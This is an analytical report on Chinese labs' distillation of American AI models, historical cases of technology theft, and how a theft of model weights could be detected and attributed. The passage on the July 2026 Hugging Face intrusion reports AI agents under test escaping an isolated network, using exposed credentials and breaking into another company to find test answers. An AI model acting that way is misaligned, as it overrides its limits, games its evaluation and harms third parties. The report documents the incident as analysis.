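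Even with the reasoning, a distiller sees less than someone who holds the weights. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student learns to match all of those probabilities, so it also learns how likely the teacher was to produce each alternative. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter post by the same researcher, says that commercial services don't reveal enough for this. A thief with the weights could calculate the full set of probabilities for any text.

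Distillation is especially useful for giving a student model a start in an area that is new to it. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A rival could collect a frontier model's solutions and use them as its first training examples. Factual knowledge transfers less well to a small student. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on questions that require recalling facts.

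A rival also cannot copy the results of reinforcement learning just by collecting another model's answers, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and the other model makes different mistakes. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that distillation can speed up or replace parts of the training process but cannot be used to steal an entire model.

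### What the companies say they found

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly about programming and using software tools. It attributed more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, on a wider range of tasks including data analysis and operating a computer, and just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

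Anthropic said it had linked each campaign with high confidence to a laboratory, using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also watched MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The alleged total averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a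 single account might not look suspicious.

All of these figures are Anthropic's own claims. The February post describes the evidence but doesn't reproduce it, and Anthropic used the findings to argue for export controls it already supported. The counts also depend on how well Anthropic separated distillation from other traffic. Resellers provided much of the access, and one ran more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

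OpenAI and Google gave less detailed accounts the same month. In a memo to the US House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and had reached the models through outside services that hid where the requests came from (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*).

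Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world and did not name a Chinese laboratory.

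The number of exchanges means little until converted into an amount of training data. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies that range to Anthropic's counts and compares the results with the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, its January 2025 reasoning model. CNAS cites an estimate that those examples totaled 6.4 billion tokens.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens | Size relative to R1's examples |
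|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 45 to 113 times |

CNAS writes that the volume taken by the first three laboratories, even divided among them, exceeds R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude", but by its own figures an equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than R1's dataset, and Interconnects expects that share to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

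### How much the copying helped

CNAS argues that distillation must be quite valuable because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market put so much effort into it. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies had to end their "reliance on shortcuts". It notes that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is relatively small, which suggests that Chinese laboratories get such data elsewhere.

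This is good evidence that distillation is worth the price, but the price is low. Even at $50 per million tokens, which Anthropic charged for Fable 5 output in June, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have cost $14 million to $36 million. A company of Alibaba's size might pay that to save its staff a few months of work. The small size of the data industry is also ambiguous evidence, because companies that can copy answers cheaply have little reason to pay people to write them.

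CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the effect directly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders don't have the model, the rest of its training data or the copied answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which calls for sanctions, also accepts that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies between laboratories.

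Experiments with open models show how close a student model can come to its teacher. With R1 as the teacher, DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the students' percentage scores with R1's.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
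|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student reached 87% of the teacher's score in science and 97% of its score on MATH, the easier of the two mathematics tests. The smallest reached less than half the teacher's score in science. No student matched the teacher on any test, even though DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning, which a company copying Claude could not. The students already had some of these abilities before DeepSeek trained them, so the scores don't isolate what distillation added.

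Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The saving was enormous on the MATH benchmark but only several-fold on GPQA, which suggests that single benchmarks are a poor guide. The open model Olmo 3 beat its best rivals of similar size across several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo 3 also used other techniques, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit for distillation. It concludes, without much confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. By comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

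Interconnects doubts that the effect would be easy to express in months. A rough conversion can use the earlier estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, it's worth about 13 months of such progress. A Chinese laboratory that is six to nine months behind would fall to 19 to 22 months behind if it lost this benefit and found no replacement.

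That figure is almost certainly too high, because a laboratory that lost access would look for other training data and probably find some. If distillation were that powerful, Chinese models should have gained ground as the campaigns grew, but the measurements described earlier conflict on whether they have. This trend is only weak evidence against such a large effect, because American spending on compute was rising over the same period and could have hidden some of the benefit.

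### Why some researchers think it matters less

The exchanges are a small fraction of a frontier model's training data. Developers first train a model on several trillion words of text, then on selected examples and by reinforcement learning. If the first stage used 10 trillion tokens, MiniMax's exchanges would amount to 1% to 3% of that. But the later stages use far less data. Olmo 3's set of selected examples had 20 billion tokens, and a set of 200 billion would be reasonable, according to Interconnects. MiniMax's or Alibaba's alleged exchanges could fill a set that large, so the small volume is evidence against a large effect only in DeepSeek's case.

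A better argument, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), is that copied answers mostly prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the largest gains. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models. The hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to check the results, and each laboratory has to do that engineering itself.

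While developing R1, DeepSeek had already tested whether the preparation was necessary by training a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of reasoning to copy. This worked, though the process was less efficient and the results were somewhat odd. A laboratory without a teacher model can also have its own model try each problem many times and train on the correct solutions, but this takes more compute.

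Chinese laboratories could also pay people for the data. American developers already buy answers from human experts through companies such as Mercor, which Beren calls distilling from humans. He thinks China has enough suitable experts and that its laboratories copy from models because it is cheaper. They could also use stolen data. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, and Toner thinks much of it could help train advanced models. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

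Chinese developers also publish original methods. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and with MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. American companies can use these methods too, so developers in each country can learn from the other.

The newest American models may not make the best teachers. Lambert says that teams building open models have had trouble getting good results from the strongest models, and that a smaller one often works better. A laboratory may also use an American model only for an early step, such as producing the data for a small model that then processes the rest. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that so many stages make it hard to tell how much the original teacher contributed.

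A follower that relies on a leader's answers also has to wait for the leader to release a model, and then needs time to collect the answers and train on them. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 to have been distilled from it. A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. Anthropic's Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Opus model, and Interconnects attributes much of this to good distillation inside the company. But by the time a Chinese student surpasses an American teacher, the teacher's developer will often have a newer model.

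Anthropic's June letter called distillation a way for China to reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. GLM-5.3 provides an informal test of that claim. Z.ai had little opportunity to collect answers to hacking problems from models that capable, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos and given Fable 5 strong safeguards. If GLM-5.3 is in the same class as Mythos Preview at hacking, as Anthropic claims, Z.ai probably developed most of those abilities itself, though programming skills copied from other models may have helped.

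Distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories a lot of money and some months of work, though the time saved is less certain. If it does save time, the measured lead understates how far ahead the United States would be if the copying stopped. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. The comparison fits China's ability to advance without copying, but it fits the danger from China's present models less well, because a copied hacking skill does as much damage as an original one.

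### From copied answers to stolen weights

Distillation offers some evidence that one theft would not end the American lead. Chinese laboratories have apparently obtained millions of answers from the best public models and are still behind. Copied abilities go out of date, so the follower has to keep copying newer models.

But a rival that stole the weights would have the finished model, including everything it had learned through reinforcement learning, and could continue that training from the model's own attempts. A distiller has only the model's answers, and has to start from a weaker model and repeat much of the work. Distillation is therefore a poor guide to the first few months after a theft, when the thief could use the stolen model as it was.

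The advantage is smaller if the thief wants the weights mainly as a teacher for another model. At the speed assumed earlier for a model like Mistral Large 4, 100 servers would need 1 to 2.5 months to match the volume of Alibaba's alleged campaign, which took 1.5 months through the public service. The stolen teacher would provide better material, because the thief could see its reasoning and probabilities and remove its refusals. But the thief would still have to turn that material into a better student, which is difficult even for researchers who can use any teacher they like.

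In some respects, distillation is more useful than stealing weights. A laboratory can fit the student model to its own chips and sell it openly under its own name. It can also switch to a better teacher model the day after one comes out, as MiniMax allegedly did, whereas a thief would have to break in again. Distillation therefore resembles a series of partial thefts, which might do more for China's commercial models over several years than a single theft of weights.

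Outsiders have no answers to copy from a model that its developer keeps to itself, so past distillation is weak evidence of what stealing such a model would do. Google reported no direct attacks on its frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracked in 2025, and noted that rivals can now copy some abilities through ordinary access without breaking in. That could change if companies get better at stopping such copying. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls distillation ultimately a technical problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, and his company looks for users who score its models' answers or try to extract their reasoning.

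## What did earlier thefts of technology achieve?

Older thefts are a better guide to what a state gains by stealing a whole technology than distillation, which copies only part of a model. In the four cases here, theft saved time or money, but no country caught up by theft alone. The thieves still had to build the industry that could make what the stolen documents described, and to learn skills that nobody had written down. Economists call such skills, like those of an experienced welder or the people who keep a chip factory running, tacit knowledge. Absorption means turning a foreign technology into something a country's own engineers can make and improve.

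### The Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the British and American bomb projects during the Second World War, confessed to having spied for the Soviet Union since 1942, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. He passed on details of the American atomic bomb and later of early work on the hydrogen bomb. He was one of several Soviet sources. *Rare Photos of the Soviet Bomb Project* (2012) describes Soviet drawings of the bomb's body and electrical systems that are labeled first in English and then in Russian, evidence that the designs came from the American project.

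The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed 49 months later, in August 1949. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Klaus Fuchs brought the Soviet test forward by six months to two years. The Nuclear Museum gives one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the Western scientists who passed on secrets. By these estimates, the Soviet Union would have been 55 to 73 months behind without the theft, and the spies shortened that delay by between a tenth and a third.

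These estimates are judgements, and some of the people who made them had reputations at stake. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information lay behind the bomb. The scientists were furious and published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends, but said it had left many questions for them to answer. The CIA's 1946 forecast provides a rough check, because the agency did not yet know about Fuchs, whom codebreakers identified only in 1949. The agency expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The middle of that range is about two years after the actual test, which fits the higher estimates, but a four-year range would fit most of the others too.

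Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet bomb project, says in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that the spies saved one or two years at most. Soviet workers still had to make the conventional explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the project priority for the country's resources and put hundreds of institutes and factories to work on it. German scientists helped with enriching uranium. A country without such an industry could have had the same papers and still failed to build a bomb.

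A temporary gain from theft can matter a great deal if a crisis occurs while it lasts. The Korean War began ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test, so without the theft of bomb secrets, Stalin might have faced the war with no tested bomb. History Today considers the year or two the Soviets gained insignificant in a confrontation that lasted decades, which is fair for the Cold War as a whole.

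### East German industrial espionage

Economists have a much better measurement for East Germany, because many of its spies' careful records survived. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and the Stasi, the East German secret police, stole much of what the country couldn't buy. It also took requests from companies. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and a source code-named Joker obtained the technology in September 1988.

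In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the Stasi's database to estimate what such thefts were worth. The database lists almost 190,000 pieces of information from nearly 3,000 informants, with a date, source and keywords for each. The researchers used the keywords to match about 150,000 of these items to 16 industries. Two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics. Their working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the method in detail.

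They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. Their main test compared how much stolen information an industry received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They allowed for the initial size of the gap and for ordinary research, using patent applications as a stand-in for the latter. An industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, a typical difference, narrowed its gap by about 7%.

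The Stasi may have chosen industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the test using only the flow of information they would have expected from informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi could not easily move to another industry. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both versions gave larger effects than the main test. They found no consistent effect when they compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that had no access to what the Stasi stole. These results make it fairly likely that the spying caused the gain.

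The published estimate is that East German productivity, as a share of West German productivity, would have been 13.3% lower in 1989 without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15% higher than it would have been, and values the gain at roughly €10 billion a year. The working paper's estimate was less than half as large, so the figure depends heavily on the method. The table uses the working paper's lower figures because that paper also reports the electronics industry separately.

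| West German productivity as a multiple of East German | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 industries | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

On these figures, East Germany caught up a little over the period, but without its spies it would have ended about as far behind as it began. (The published estimate would raise the 3.1 in the last column to about 3.3.) In electronics, where the Stasi concentrated its efforts, theft slowed the country's decline a good deal, but it still fell further behind. Electronics is the closest of the 16 industries to AI, because its technology was changing so quickly.

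Spying also displaced East German research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, and in the working paper's simulation this cancelled roughly a quarter of the benefit. The historian Kristie Macrakis thinks the damage was worse, arguing that the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs and that the programme ultimately failed. Glitz and Meyersson disagree, and their data support them on productivity. The programme was also cheap. The last head of the foreign intelligence service put its yearly operating budget at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks, while even the working paper's lower estimate of the benefit was €4.6 billion for 1988. The budget figure may leave a lot out, but a state can evidently have good reason to keep stealing technology even if it never catches up.

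Stolen technology helped East Germany most where the productivity gap was smallest. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, each stolen item had about three times the effect it had in the quarter with the next-smallest gap. Where the gap was largest, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Presumably the stronger industries had engineers and equipment that could use what the spies brought in. The Soviet Union, with a less advanced industrial base, often failed to use what it stole, and the technology frequently led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

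### Fighter aircraft

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli are more sceptical about what theft can achieve with modern weapons. They compare two attempts to match a rival's best equipment. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, and Imperial Germany soon built ships as good. China has had far more trouble matching American jet fighters, even though its spies could use the internet.

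They attribute the difference to complexity. Parts of a machine can interfere with one another, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A machine with 100 parts has about 5,000 pairs, while one with 10,000 parts has about 50 million. Designers can ignore most of those pairs, but they have to find out which ones matter. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis write that very small mistakes can make a modern aircraft fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures, so its makers spend years testing and refining it. Stolen drawings show the design that passed the tests, but seldom everything the engineers tried first or why it didn't work.

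In the second part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis say that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance on each flight, an air force would lose an aircraft roughly every thousand flights. The Gillis found China behind in engines, stealth and aerospace software, and pointed to similar trouble with the J-15, an older-generation fighter. China had developed the J-15 from a Soviet prototype that it acquired from Ukraine, so its engineers had a real aircraft to take apart, but that still did not teach them everything they needed to know.

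Robert Farley, who also studies military technology, objects in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Gillis left out legal barriers. He argues that export controls and intellectual property law keep China away from parts of the industrial base it would need to imitate American weapons. He adds that the arms trade also spreads technology, and that the Gillis did not discuss it at length. Stolen designs are worth little if complexity alone is holding China back, but they might be much more useful if trade restrictions are a large part of the obstacle and the thief can also get the right parts and machine tools.

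China's progress also makes the strong version of the Gillis' argument hard to accept. CNAS (2019) noted that the Soviet Union never matched American military technology but that China might. In 2021 the US Defense Department judged that China was at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) cites that judgement and says China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology has worked well in some major military areas, although advanced technologies remain difficult to copy. China put its J-20 stealth fighter into service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, so complexity probably delayed imitation by years without preventing it.

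### Chinese industrial espionage since the 2000s

China sought more than weapons technology. Lohn traces its campaign of theft back more than twenty years to Titan Rain, a series of attacks on the US government and defence contractors. In 2009, Operation Aurora took intellectual property from large American technology companies.

Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, divide the path from a stolen file to a successful product into three steps. In acquisition, a hacker or an insider gets the data. In absorption, government bodies and companies pass the data to people who can understand and use it. In application, the resulting product has to do well against competitors. Each step loses some of the value; for example, if half survived each step, an eighth would be left.

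Lindsay (2015), in *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, thought China failed to use much of what it stole. Its hackers collected more than anyone could read, and its bureaucracy was too divided to share the material well. A unit that steals a design may not know which factory could use it. Lindsay observed that China struggled to gain an advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legally, especially in the most sophisticated industries. He and Cheung also warned that relying too much on espionage could hold China back, much as espionage had reduced patenting in East Germany.

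Some of this now looks too confident, because Chinese laboratories are only months behind in AI. Difficulty absorbing foreign technology is clearly not a permanent Chinese weakness. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* had already attributed better Chinese weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with access to foreign technology, some of it through espionage. On that account, theft and industrial skill made each other more useful. Outsiders don't know how much of the progress came from theft, because they have no Chinese equivalent of the Stasi's database.

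China has also tried to get tacit knowledge by hiring the people who have it. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes a national plan for recruiting foreign experts, which seeks people in senior technical or management positions at internationally renowned companies. When the United States was catching up with Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, American industrial spies likewise looked for skilled workers who could run and maintain the machines, as well as the machines. Recruitment can be legal, and an engineer who moves can keep solving new problems long after a stolen document is out of date.

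### How far the comparison holds for model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to manufacture anything, as most of these earlier thieves did. The stolen copy is exact, so it has none of the tiny manufacturing faults that ruin a jet engine, and further copies cost almost nothing to make. The thief does need chips to run the model, as the Soviet Union needed plutonium for its bomb, but a few hundred would be enough for espionage, and China already has them. A thief who uses the model as it is would therefore probably benefit sooner than the historical cases suggest.

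Stolen silkworms are a closer parallel to a stolen model in one respect, because they could be reproduced without a factory. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China with the help of the Byzantine emperor. Silk workshops soon spread across the eastern Mediterranean, and China permanently lost its monopoly. But silkworms were not improving quickly, so the Byzantines could go on breeding the same ones for centuries, whereas a stolen model that nobody improved would fall behind the frontier within a year.

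To keep up, the thief would have to build the next model. The older cases apply again here, because weights reveal little about how they were trained. In one way, a thief may learn less from weights than from a stolen design, because it can use the model straight away without learning how to train one. Soviet engineers had to build reactors and laboratories before they could use what Fuchs gave them, and they then had those facilities for later weapons. They tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the first American one.

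The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. Spies may have saved the Soviet bomb project two years, which is more than twice the present American lead in AI, so only the proportions are worth comparing. In the earlier illustration of a stolen model that the thief never improves, the average lead over the following year shrank by a sixth if it began at four months and by a little over a third if it began at nine. The spies shortened the Soviet project's delay by between a tenth and a third. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the illustration rests on invented assumptions and the bomb project was a race to a single event.

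The East German results give some reason to expect a theft of AI technology to achieve more than the average East German theft did. Stolen information helped most in industries that were already near the frontier, and Chinese AI laboratories are very near it. Stasi evaluators gave their highest rating to only about 3% of the items they graded, and those items had by far the largest effect on productivity per item. The weights of a leading model, or the methods behind it, would surely belong in that class, so the average effect of thousands of minor thefts is a poor guide to the effect of stealing them.

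Stolen models would probably displace less domestic research in China than stolen technology did in East Germany. A Chinese laboratory that received a stolen model might neglect its own research, but the need for secrecy would keep the model from most other Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories would still be competing with one another and would have no reason to slow down.

Tacit knowledge may also protect AI companies less than it protected jet engine makers because, as Lohn points out, businesses are now writing it down for AI tools to use. Some people already keep what he calls "memory palaces", organised recordings of every interaction, stored in formats that are easy to steal. AI developers are likely to write down more than most businesses. Anthropic's Claude already leads part of the company's own research. To do such work, a model needs instructions, data and the results of earlier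 experiments, and much of that will be text that a thief could copy.

A thief would still have to work out which records mattered, and in 2015 Lindsay thought Chinese espionage was failing at this step. But language models are good at sorting through large amounts of text, so a stolen archive is easier to use now than it was then. The stolen model could even help. Some knowledge would still exist only in researchers' heads, such as a sense of which results to distrust. That share will shrink as AI companies hand more of their research to their models, and a thief who stole both the weights and the records would then be much better placed to build the next model.

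## Could the victim tell who took the model?

A company can respond to a theft only if it knows that someone has copied its weights, and a government can punish the thief only if it has a good idea who that was. Investigators call this work attribution. For a stolen model, they have to answer four questions:

1. Did anyone copy the weights?
2. Which machines and people did it?
3. Did a government order, back or tolerate it?
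4. Can the victim convince others without exposing its sources?

### How investigators build a case

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, rather than the common view of it as a technical problem that investigators either can or can't solve. At the tactical level, technicians work out how the intruder got in and what they did. At the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other knowledge, such as which groups have the skill and would want the material. At the strategic level, officials ask who was responsible and why, and decide how to respond.

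To find out whether anyone copied a file, technicians compare records of who opened it with records of data leaving the network. If the company didn't keep those records, or the intruder deleted them, it may never know.

Intruders usually work through other people's computers, so tracing the connection back one step seldom identifies them. Analysts also look for habits, such as reusing certain programs or working at certain hours. A careful intruder can imitate another group's habits, so investigators want several kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake together.

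The victim's computers rarely contain evidence of who gave the orders. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) gives the example of attacks that disrupted the websites of large American banks. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility, researchers disagreed about whether to believe it, and Senator Joe Lieberman said Iran had done it in response to US sanctions. In 2016, years after the attacks, American prosecutors publicly charged seven Iranians whose employers had worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

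The best evidence of who ordered a hack is often an intercepted message or an informant, and a government that publishes it may lose the source. Governments therefore tend to publish their conclusions with little of the evidence. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, blamed China-linked hackers for breaking into several telecoms companies, according to Pitas's *Suspected China-linked hack on US telecoms worst in nation's history, senator says*. China's embassy called such claims disinformation, so outsiders had to decide which government to trust. Rid and Buchanan favoured publishing more detail, partly so that other experts could check the work.

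American intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. Analysts also rate their confidence as low, moderate or high based on the quality of the evidence, so they can judge something very likely with only moderate confidence.

Uncertainty also grows with each further question. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that someone copied the weights. They are 80% sure that, if the weights were copied, a particular group did it, and 75% sure that, if that group did it, a government gave the order. The probability that all three are true is 54%.

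### What is different about weights

When someone copies a model's weights, the company's own copy still works exactly as before, and customers see no difference. The only signs of the theft may be an unusual entry in an access log or some extra network traffic.

The size of the weights file, which RAND thought would help defenders, helps less against a thief who copies it slowly. The weights of Mistral Large 4 take up about a terabyte. Copying them over 30 days would use an average of 0.4 megabytes a second, less than a high-definition video stream. A company that watched only for sudden surges in traffic could miss that. Recording every program's access to the weights would give it a better chance of noticing. But developers constantly copy weights themselves, because a popular model runs on many servers and sometimes in other companies' data centres.

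An insider makes the first two questions harder to answer. The logs might show an authorised employee opening files needed for the job, and investigators would have to show that the employee also took them out of the company. Even then, they might be unable to prove a connection to a government, as the Linwei Ding case showed.

A criminal might also steal weights and sell them to a state. Technical evidence would then lead to the criminal and not to the state, which would never have touched the victim's network. The state might have ordered the theft, or it might have learned of it only when the criminal offered to sell the weights. The effect on the American lead would be the same either way, but the case for retaliation would be much weaker if the state had only bought the weights.

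### Comparing a suspect model with the original

The developer can compare a suspicious model with its own. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) divides the methods into watermarks, which the developer puts into a model beforehand, and fingerprints, which are distinctive features the model already has. Fingerprints are more useful to a developer that didn't expect a theft, because it still has the original and can look for them after the theft.

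The comparison is easiest when investigators have the suspect's weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two companies that train models separately end up with very different weights even if they use the same design. A copy has the same weights as the original, and a small amount of further training changes most of them only slightly. But a thief is unlikely to hand them over, so much of the research concerns models that investigators can only send prompts to through an ordinary service.

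*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) sets two requirements for a fingerprint used to identify a stolen model. It must be absent from models that others trained independently, or the victim will accuse innocent companies. It must also survive further training and compression, or a thief could escape detection by making ordinary changes.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the order of the training data. A model predicts examples from late in its training slightly better than early ones. If a suspect model also does better on the original's late examples, it probably descends from the original, because an unrelated model would not have been trained on them in that order. Developers usually shuffle their training examples at random, so the original's developer can calculate how often chance alone would produce so close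 a match. The researchers tried this on more than 40 retrained versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, chance would have produced such a match less than about once in 100 million tries.

That is much stronger evidence than investigators usually have about an intrusion. But further training weakens it, because new examples fade the traces of the old ones. A thief might hide the stolen model's origin by training it for long enough, though this would take compute. The models in the experiment were also far smaller than today's frontier models.

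Researchers also tend to assume that the suspect isn't trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's written answers and allows for the ordinary changes that companies make to models. It assumes that nobody has altered the model or its service to detect the test questions or change the answers. A company that has only broken a licence might not make such alterations, but a state hiding a theft would have a strong reason to.

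If an intelligence agency kept the stolen model to itself, investigators would have no public service to test, but they might still recover messages or programs that the model had written during an attack. The palimpsest paper also covers cases where the developer has only text, such as posts from a social media bot. If the text matched its model, the developer could search its records for a customer request that produced it. Finding none would suggest that somebody was running a private copy, and for an unreleased model a match alone would be alarming. But nobody appears to have shown that such matching works on the short programs and commands that hackers leave behind.

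Even a conclusive match would only identify the model. The company running it might have bought the weights from a criminal or downloaded them after a leak.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, showed how misleading early evidence can be. On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had used AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and within hours it had a timeline of the attack, a list of the credentials involved and a way to separate real damage from decoys.

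It had learned a great deal about what the agents did, but didn't know which model they used or who was responsible. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight one without restrictions.

Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which the company had reduced their safeguards. The models had escaped from an isolated network and, according to OpenAI, gone to Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release carried out most of the attack.

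The agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI wrote in its later technical report that it noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day. Hugging Face learned who was responsible about a week after the intrusion ended because OpenAI had investigated itself and come forward. The Record noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

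The agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and had relayed their traffic through one of them. Without OpenAI's records, an investigator tracing that traffic back from Hugging Face might have reached the account's innocent owner first.

Nobody had ordered the agents' attack, but an outsider would also have had trouble believing that. Suppose the agents had taken an unreleased model from a laboratory in Beijing instead. Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to an American company that does business with the US government. The US government would have said it was an accident during a test, but a state that had ordered such a theft could say the same, and the Chinese government could not have checked the claim without seeing OpenAI's private records.

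### The breach of a US intelligence network

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies had found a breach in a system for analysing public and commercially available information. According to the article, which The Straits Times carried as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), investigators did not know who was responsible. Two people familiar with the matter said early signs suggested China. One of those signs was the use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer.

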